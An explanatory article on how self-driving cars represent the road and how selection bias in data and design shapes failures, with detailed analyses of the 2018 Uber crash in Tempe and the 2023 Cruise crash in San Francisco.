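# Domain modelling and selection bias in autonomous driving: what a car's model of the road leaves out

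## How a self-driving car represents the road, and how selection enters

A self-driving car is a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Waymo, which Google's parent company Alphabet owns, runs self-driving taxis in more than ten American cities. Many ordinary cars instead have a driver assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises and must be able to take over at any time. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International usually called J3016, defines the usual terms and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Driver assistance systems are Levels 1 and 2, and ADSs are Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system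 can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, and a Level 5 system would work wherever a competent human can drive.

Every self-driving car acts on a representation of the road, its domain model. This consists of a declared set of operating conditions, usually a map, the types of object the software can tell apart, predictions of how each type moves, and whatever the car's neural networks have learned from recorded driving. Engineers choose some of these parts and others depend on the training data, but both kinds leave something out. Selection bias is the error that arises when the recorded or tested cases differ systematically from those the car meets in service.

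### One street scene, from sensors to steering

Suppose a delivery van is stopped at the kerb on a two-lane city street on a wet evening. Road workers have put up a temporary stop sign a little further on, and an electric scooter rider comes out from behind the van.

The car can represent only what its sensors register. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds. Cameras pick up the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar uses laser light to measure distance and capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo's newest taxi has 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras alone. On the wet street,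 drops on a lens may blur the rider into the background while the radar still detects a moving object. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing. Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to dispute that later processing cannot recover a rider who left no trace in the sensor data.

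A high-definition map is a stored, detailed survey of the road. Waymo treats it as a "prior", meaning information the system has before its sensors observe the road, so the onboard computer can focus its processing on whatever is new. If a temporary stop sign is not on the map, the car will stop only if its cameras detect the sign, its software recognises it, and the system gives that observation more weight than the map.

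Perception software then groups the sensor readings into objects and assigns each a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch (2024) discuss electric scooters in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Nobody foresaw the scooters, many datasets contain none, and a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The score attached to the label gives little warning of the error. A common type of network divides a total of one among its listed classes, so a high score for "pedestrian" means that the rider fits that class better than the others. Abrecht and colleagues stress that nobody should read such a score as the probability that the label is right, because the score presupposes a closed world in which every object belongs to a listed class.

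Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that the system represents them as one object with a position, a speed and a history. Small changes between video frames may cause a detector to find an object, lose it and find it again, or cause the object's confidence score to swing widely, and the tracker has to fill the gaps.

Path prediction estimates where the object will go. In two seconds, a person walking at about 1.4 metres a second covers less than 3 metres, while a scooter at 20 km/h covers about 11. A prediction based only on the pedestrian label would place the rider close to the van when the scooter is already in the car's lane. Real systems also use measured speed, which removes much of this error once the tracker has a few good readings. They still use the label to predict where such a person will turn, wait or stop.

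Finally, the planner chooses a trajectory, the path and speed the car will follow over the next few seconds. Waymo adds a validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer independent, but *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes the component that predicts other road users and generates trajectories as also supplying signals for validating them. A rider missing from that component's input may therefore also be missing from part of the check.

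An ADS that cannot handle a scene can use remote assistance or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. In remote assistance, a human elsewhere gives the driverless car information or advice but does not steer it. SAE International offers two examples: a remote assistant supplies a path around unannounced roadworks, and an assistant looks through the cameras of a car that has stopped for a large object in its lane and identifies the object as an empty bag. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an ADS should reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The standard allows the car to stop in its lane or leave the traffic first, depending on the failure and the surroundings. Both options require the ADS to detect a problem, and a high score for the scooter rider as a pedestrian gives it no indication of one.

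### Systems without a list of classes

The chain from sensors to planner is a modular design, in which engineers can inspect what passes between the stages. Waymo began with many specialised networks, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and has gradually merged them into fewer, larger ones. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

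A network of this kind has no hand-written list of object classes. It learns whatever distinctions help it drive well on its training examples. This avoids one source of error, because no rule forces the scooter rider into an ill-fitting category. But engineers can no longer read a list of classes to see that scooters are missing, and they cannot find that gap by reading millions of learned parameters. Whether the network treats the rider sensibly depends on whether the recordings contained enough scooter riders, and engineers can find out only by testing it with scooters.

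Waymo objects that such networks are black boxes, and Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours also protect its head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still reveal a faster path. The designs are more alike than the argument suggests. Waymo's own system passes learned numerical descriptions between its components but also keeps explicit objects and a road layout; Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls it a hybrid. For selection bias, the important difference is whether something is missing from a list that people wrote or from the data they collected.

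### The declared domain, the software and the road

The outermost part of the domain model is the operational design domain (ODD), which J3016 defines as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a feature for driving on motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, where the road is well marked and has no construction.

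It is easy to take an ODD for a measurement of what the car can do. It is a declaration of design intent. The manufacturer draws the boundary, usually around the technology's limits, though a footnote in J3016 concedes that revenue and risk management may shape it too. The standard itself imposes no requirements. Three things therefore need separating:

- the declared domain, which is the ODD as the developer states it;
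- the domain the software can handle, which depends on its sensors, classes, rules and training;
- the roads as they are, with everything that happens on them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws the same distinction with three regions: W is the real world, C is the ODD inside it, and M is the learned model, which only approximates C. Its example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may never learn the sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. A network can also fail to learn a sign because the developers tuned its training for the best overall score, which is a fault in model-building rather than data collection.

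Specifying the ODD more exactly would only partly close the gap between C and M. A description of an intersection can list lanes, lights and types of road user. To match the detail a camera network works with, it would also have to cover illumination, colour, texture and every combination of them, which Abrecht and colleagues consider practically impossible. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the domain fully. According to *Setting AI in context* (2022), people who build these systems also share no common way of defining an ODD, even though nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside it.

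A developer that finds a gap can improve the software or narrow the declared domain. Waymo has mostly widened its domain, one condition at a time. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions its cars already handle, with snowier winter weather still to come. Regulators can also narrow the domain, as California did when it ordered Waymo off freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

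### Selection bias as a ratio

Let x stand for a driving case, with everything about it that matters: place, light, weather, who is on the road and what they do. Cases occur in service with probability p(x). Training and test sets contain only the cases that somebody recorded and kept, and these follow a different distribution, p(x | selected), the probability of x given selection. Bayes' rule connects the two:

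p(x | selected) = p(selected | x) × p(x) / p(selected)

The two distributions would be identical if every case had the same chance of selection, but in practice the chance varies. Test drivers work certain hours in certain cities, some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to stage, and a fleet mostly records roads on which it already drives. Human supervision also affects what is recorded, because when a safety driver takes over early, the recording never shows what the software would have done next. Waymo makes a similar argument for fully driverless miles, saying they reveal situations that human supervisors might smooth over without realising it.

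To correct a test average for selection, an analyst gives each recorded case a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / p(x | selected) = p(selected) / p(selected | x)

Reweighting gives more weight to cases that are under-represented in the recording and less to those that are over-represented. The weight is calculated by dividing by p(selected | x), so it is undefined where that probability is zero. No reweighting can correct for a kind of case that occurs on the road but never in the data.

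Suppose night rain makes up 0.1% of a detector's test miles and 2% of its service miles, and that pedestrians appear equally often per mile in all conditions. Suppose also that the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in night rain and 1% in other conditions.

Test average: 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 1% = 1.02%

Service average: 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.38%

| | Test | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles in night rain | 0.1% | 2% |
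| Average miss rate | 1.02% | 1.38% |
| Share of all misses that occur in night rain | 2% | 29% |

The last row matters more than the fairly small gap between the averages, because it affects what the developers do next. Suppose they can either halve the miss rate in night rain, to 10%, or cut the rate everywhere else from 1% to 0.9%. On the test set, the night-rain repair lowers the average by 0.01 percentage points and the general repair lowers it by 0.10, so the general repair appears ten times as effective. In service, the night-rain repair lowers the average by 0.20 points and the general repair by 0.10, so a team that trusted its test average would choose the wrong repair.

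Weighting corrects the average. Each night-rain case gets a weight of 2 / 0.1 = 20, every other case gets a weight of about 0.98, and the weighted test result comes to 1.38%. But weighting also makes the result less certain, because only 100 of the 100,000 test encounters took place in night rain, with about 20 misses. A sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%, and the weight of 20 magnifies that uncertainty in the overall result.

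Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same argument using an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy; another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, which has roughly three dogs for every four cats, its true accuracy would be 90.7%, and both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match this ratio. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set must contain every condition in proportion to how often it occurs.

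Not every dataset should mirror the road, because a representative sample contains very few of the events that kill people. Abrecht and colleagues note that standard training counts each example equally, whereas a safety engineer multiplies an event's frequency by its severity, and they accept deliberate oversampling of rare, dangerous cases. They also want developers to measure performance separately for slices, which are subsets of cases that share a condition, such as children at night. Oversampling is compatible with the need for representative data as long as someone records how the sample differs from the road. A test set that is half night rain is useful for studying night rain, but the analyst has to weight the results before using them to estimate the overall miss rate.

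Weighting also assumes that the detector performs the same in recorded night rain as in night rain on the road. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. If the test rain was drizzle and the service rain is a downpour, the label "night rain" covers both, and the weight of 20 is applied to the detector's performance in the wrong kind of rain. p(x) also changes over time, so the correct weight for electric scooters was zero until they appeared on the road.

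### Three kinds of omission

A car's model can omit something entirely because the class list has no entry for it, the motion model doesn't include its behaviour, or the data contain no examples of it. The software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Average test results cannot reveal such a gap if the test set has the same gap, and driving more miles on the same roads may not fill it. Someone has to anticipate or encounter the missing case, then change the design or deliberately collect examples.

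Other things are represented but have too few examples in the data. Night rain in the worked example is one case. Wheelchair users are another, and Abrecht and colleagues mention that they are rarer in traffic than people on foot and therefore rarer in the data. The software has the right class but misses too many of the people in these cases. Slices and weights reveal this weakness if someone has thought to define the slice, and targeted recording can reduce it. The work has no natural end because of the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common.

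A car may also fail to detect that it has left its ODD. A developer may properly exclude heavy snow from an automated truck's ODD, but the exclusion only protects people if the truck detects that the snow has become heavy. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks the safety claim for such a truck into steps: the system must classify the weather correctly, compare it with the permitted conditions, conclude that it has left its ODD, and carry out a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. If any step fails, the safety claim fails. The paper suggests tracking the first step over time by measuring the share of snowfalls that the system fails to detect.

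J3016 leaves some judgement to the system at the boundary of the ODD. Weather and road markings can change within seconds, and a passing change does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. The standard describes a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. The feature may drive through a short faded stretch using its map or the car ahead, but should ask the human to take over if the lines stay obscured for longer. This is sensible because a car that stopped at every worn marking would create other dangers. It also means that the system judges whether it can still detect the lines, even though it may be misreading the road.

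The snow detector is usually a learned classifier too, so it misses some snow and depends on its training data. A fleet that stays off the road in heavy snow records little of it, so the data are thinnest for the condition the detector is meant to recognise. Similarly, Abrecht and colleagues point out that estimates of a network's own uncertainty become less reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

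## A pedestrian outside a crosswalk: Uber in Tempe, 2018

A car can fail without leaving its ODD. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the ADS was controlling the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's logs and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the system logged no sensor fault. The software failed in how it labelled her and predicted her path.

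Uber had declared a fairly wide domain for Tempe. Its cars could drive themselves only on routes it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways. Uber ruled out heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated snow on the road, but allowed wet roads and any lighting, including darkness. The software enforced only the map limit, as it could not be engaged off the mapped routes, and the operator had to judge the weather. On the night of the crash, the road was dry, the street lights were on, the speed limit was 45 mph and the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. The drive met every declared condition, but none of those conditions concerned how pedestrians behave.

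### How the software predicted paths

The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then generated several possible paths from the object's tracking history (the positions it had already occupied) and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle in a travel lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane.

The software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only while it kept detecting the person as a pedestrian. It also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated that object's current position as fixed, and counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software made a new prediction without using the object's earlier tracking history.

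Assigning no typical goal to an unknown object is reasonable, but discarding its history is harder to defend. An object's past positions do not depend on what it is, so the software discarded good measurements when only the classification was in doubt.

Labels also change often in lidar tracking. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that correctly labelled 47 of 48 tracked objects, judged by the label each one held for most of its track. An object could still pass through several classes as its estimated size grew. The one error was a cyclist who looked as narrow as a pedestrian while riding straight towards the sensor. The paper suggests giving the system more memory, so that it favours the most probable class over the whole track. Uber's software did the reverse, and Herzberg, on foot beside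 a bicycle, was likely to receive conflicting labels.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data. The "left lane" is the through lane to the left of the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
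| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying put and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history, and at every change but the last it predicted that she would stay still. When a label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it switched between these two predictions, neither of which had her crossing the road.

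Her real movement was simple enough to extrapolate by hand. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb when the radar detected her. Going by the lane widths, she had moved roughly 3 metres further 1.7 seconds later, when she had just entered the left lane, 3.9 seconds before the impact. At that pace she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in about 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the impact. In the log, she is first partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. Real measurements are noisier, but a straight line through her earlier positions would have given a usable warning while the car was still about 74 metres away.

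The prediction at 1.5 seconds was especially harmful because the software treated her as a fixed object at the left of the lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the manoeuvre was no longer possible. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

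The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so its rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks never applied. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, which is a fair summary of the design but can mislead about this crash. In its timeline section, the NTSB attributes the missing label to her being away from a crosswalk. However, the rules it describes use crosswalks to assign goals, not labels, and it says in its analysis that the software could identify pedestrians. On the logged evidence, the wrong labels and the discarded history were the main failures. The missing goal made things worse because, without one, even a correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. Unstable labels were not unique to Uber, since *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) also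 describes intermittent classification of the pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise collision.

### Why the car did not brake

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. At that maximum rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In an emergency, the ADS held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for nonexistent hazards. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

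If the software concluded that braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it concluded that a crash was certain, the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, confirms that the ADS would not apply maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

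In Tempe the emergency began 1.2 seconds before the impact. The suppression ended with 0.2 seconds left, and the alert sounded. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path earlier. At 2.6 seconds before the impact it was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, and the logged speeds put it about 50 metres from the point of collision. With braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant, the stopping distance is:

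v² / 2a = 19.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 m

The limit on build-up makes it longer. During the 1.4 seconds in which deceleration rises from zero to 7 m/s², the car loses 4.9 m/s and covers:

19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.6 m

The car would then have been travelling at 15.0 m/s and, at the maximum braking Uber allowed, would have needed another 16 metres to stop. The total is about 42 metres, so it would have stopped with some 8 metres to spare. By the same calculation, the last moment for such a stop was about 2.2 seconds before the impact, a second before the software recognised the danger.

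By 1.2 seconds the car was only about 22 metres away. The same method shows how much difference braking could still have made at that point:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of collision |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | about 23 mph |
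| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (full braking on that road) | stops about 1.5 m short |

The last two rows are idealised, because no brakes reach full force instantly. Still, the table suggests that the seconds lost before the emergency mattered most, followed by the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The much-criticised second of suppression mattered less. If the ADS had braked immediately but kept to that limit, it would have taken only about 4 mph off the impact speed.

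The car could also have slowed earlier, without knowing what the object was. *Fast or Accurate* (2022) argues that, with no other cars on the road, the ADS could safely have slowed down while it resolved the inaccuracy. If the car had braked gently, at 2 m/s², from 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have reached the crossing point about a second later and at roughly half the speed, and Herzberg would have walked nearly two metres further. Uber was worried about false alarms that caused violent manoeuvres. Easing off unnecessarily for an object that keeps changing class near the car's lane is a much less serious mistake, although a car that slowed for every unstable label would be slow and irritating, and drivers behind might not expect it.

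### What Uber could have known

Features of the road suggested that people might cross there. Next to the crash site, the wide median had an X-shaped layout of red brick that looked like a path, and four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, the nearest of which was 380 feet (116 metres) away. At the NTSB's request, the city counted pedestrians and cyclists along about 500 feet of the avenue in June 2018, and found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours. This count is weak evidence because a musical event was taking place nearby, and the NTSB cautions that the usual count is smaller, "possibly considerably smaller". It also does not show how many of those people crossed the road. The crash record for that stretch contained no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, so a developer who picked test cases from local crash history would have had no reason to include this one.

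Uber had much better evidence from its own operation. Its test fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves, although the NTSB wrote "occasionally" in its analysis. The company trained operators for such encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software did not list jaywalking as a possible goal. More recorded miles would not have filled this gap, because the fleet had already met jaywalkers and the selection took place when engineers wrote the motion model.

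The omitted case was not rare, either. *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that 73% of the pedestrians killed in the country in 2024 died away from intersections and 76% died in the dark. Not all of them were crossing, so these figures do not measure jaywalking, but they show that a developer who weights cases by severity should look first at pedestrians away from intersections and in the dark.

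Arizona law forbade Herzberg's crossing, and the NTSB found that methamphetamine may have impaired her perception and judgment. State law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway. Sally Applin, an anthropologist who studies algorithms and ethics, described engineers "programming for what should be, not what actually is" in *What self-driving cars can't recognize*, a 2019 article on Boston.com. Uber's goals for pedestrians fit that description because they followed the rule about where people may cross and didn't account for people crossing elsewhere.

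### The distracted operator

The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions none of these rules. It attributes the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The evidence for this is strong. She was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

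The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond. It put the last moment for full braking at about two seconds before the impact. The logged speeds suggest that this estimate is cautious, because the car was then still about 38 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop under full braking.

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan and colleagues,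 *What's my role*, 2024).

The operator's distraction explains why nobody corrected the software's error, but not why the software made it. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the software's known limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. It listed as contributing factors the company's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one.

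The operator and the software both help explain the crash, because Uber's design made each depend on the other. The company could justify holding back the brakes only if a human was ready to use them, and it rarely checked that one was. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, calling the actions of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", an ineffective safety culture. This helps explain why Uber left a known gap open. But safety culture is too broad a diagnosis for an engineer to work out which assumption to change, and in a car with no operator, nobody would have been there to catch the same prediction error.

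### Repairs and their limits

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor had its testing there suspended a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, in Pittsburgh, it had changed each of the rules that mattered in Tempe:

- the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed;
- it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk;
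- it no longer suppressed emergency braking, and would brake hard even if only to soften a crash;
- it could build up braking four times as fast.

Uber also went back to putting two people in each car and added a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

After the crash, Uber also restored the Volvo test car's own automatic emergency braking, which it had disabled whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars had used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on the priorities. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors were perfect and that she walked in a straight line at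 a steady pace. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result without those assumptions. In that test, a standard car of the same model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it.

The evidence for Uber's own software repair is weaker. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted her crossing and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software could therefore handle the case that had prompted the repair. However, the NTSB notes that this version also contained other changes, so the replay cannot show how much the retained history or the new goal contributed.

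Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which the car needs only about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph. Because Uber had improved the software and narrowed the declared domain at the same time, the results from that loop are weak evidence of how the new software would perform at 45 mph. Another developer has since acquired the unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

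Regulators changed less. The NTSB asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from every developer that tests an ADS on public roads, and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary reports were the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. In April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and listed the NTSB's recommendations to Arizona as awaiting a response.

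Uber's first voluntary self-assessment, published eight months after the crash, shows why evaluating such reports matters as much as the reports themselves. In it, Uber stated that its software considered how and where all "actors and objects" might move over the next ten seconds. *What self-driving cars can't recognize* points out that the self-assessment did not mention people crossing outside a crosswalk, though the reports of Waymo, Cruise, Aurora and Ford did.

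## A person under the car: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg correctly. Five years later, on the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, correctly labelled a pedestrian in central San Francisco and tracked her for more than half a minute, but still ran her over. She was crossing Fifth Street against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her with a Nissan and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

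Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two documents into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The logged times and speeds are still valuable, and several of them count against the company.

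### Before the impact

| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | Lidar detects her and the software labels her a pedestrian | Slowing for a red light |
| 7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
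| 2.0 | The software drops her track | about 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Impact | 18.6 mph |

The software correctly predicted at first that the woman would clear the car's lane before the car arrived. Koopman objects that the car acted on this prediction by more than doubling its speed while she was still in the lane. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take whatever other action is necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Because the law allows alternatives to slowing, it is arguable whether the car broke it.

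The physical effect of speeding up is clearer. If the car had held 5.5 mph until she left its lane and then accelerated exactly as it did, it would have been roughly 14 metres further back when she landed, based on the logged speeds. That would have put it about 20 metres from her instead of 6.5, and it needed about 6.5 metres to stop.

The software also had a possible warning, because from 4.8 seconds before the impact its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner only checked whether either path conflicted with the car's own and, according to Exponent, did not account for the woman and the Nissan hitting each other. Both had the right labels and reasonable predictions, but the model did not include a crash between two other road users, or what such a crash might throw into the car's lane.

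Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an event. They have a point if the software must calculate where a struck person will land, but Koopman asks for something easier. He wants the car to slow down when a person is stranded on foot among moving cars, because she is in danger whatever happens next. He notes that the pedestrian might equally have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's lane. Slowing down would have helped in either case, without the software having to predict which would occur.

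### Whether the car could have missed her

Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. But it listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

Koopman replies that the car had time to stop, citing Exponent's own calculation that braking that began 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented any contact. However, the pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. Exponent has the better argument on whether the car had time to stop, although braking earlier than it did would still have made the impact less severe.

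The answer changes if the car reacts to the first collision. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the Cruise car had about 2.1 seconds (2.9 − 0.78) to begin braking. Exponent assumes that drivers need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so the quickest drivers would barely have stopped in time and most would not have. A computer that recognised the danger should need much less than 2.1 seconds, so Exponent's doubt about whether the ADS could have avoided her is hard to reconcile with its own figures.

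Koopman also objects that the analysis judges the car by inconsistent standards. It justifies the car's speeding towards a pedestrian on the grounds that its predictions were so good, then justifies its late braking on the grounds that a human could not have reacted faster. He is right that if a developer uses a car's superior prediction to justify a smaller safety margin, the car should be held to that same standard when its prediction is incomplete.

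### From a frontal impact to a pullover

The Cruise car's software stopped tracking the woman reliably before she reached the ground. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds after hitting her, and the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent within the first second. The software still labelled her correctly on occasion until 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. By the end, the car was braking for an unknown object and an area of occupied road, with no reliable track linking either to the pedestrian it had followed across the junction.

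After the impact, a separate collision detection system selected the car's response based on several factors, including the type of object and which side of the car had been hit. It treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Because of this cautious rule, the unstable label caused no further harm.

The system took the pedestrian's position from whatever object track was available just before the impact. By then, the lidars supplying the system had only one of her legs in view, raised and bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the system classed a frontal impact as a side impact.

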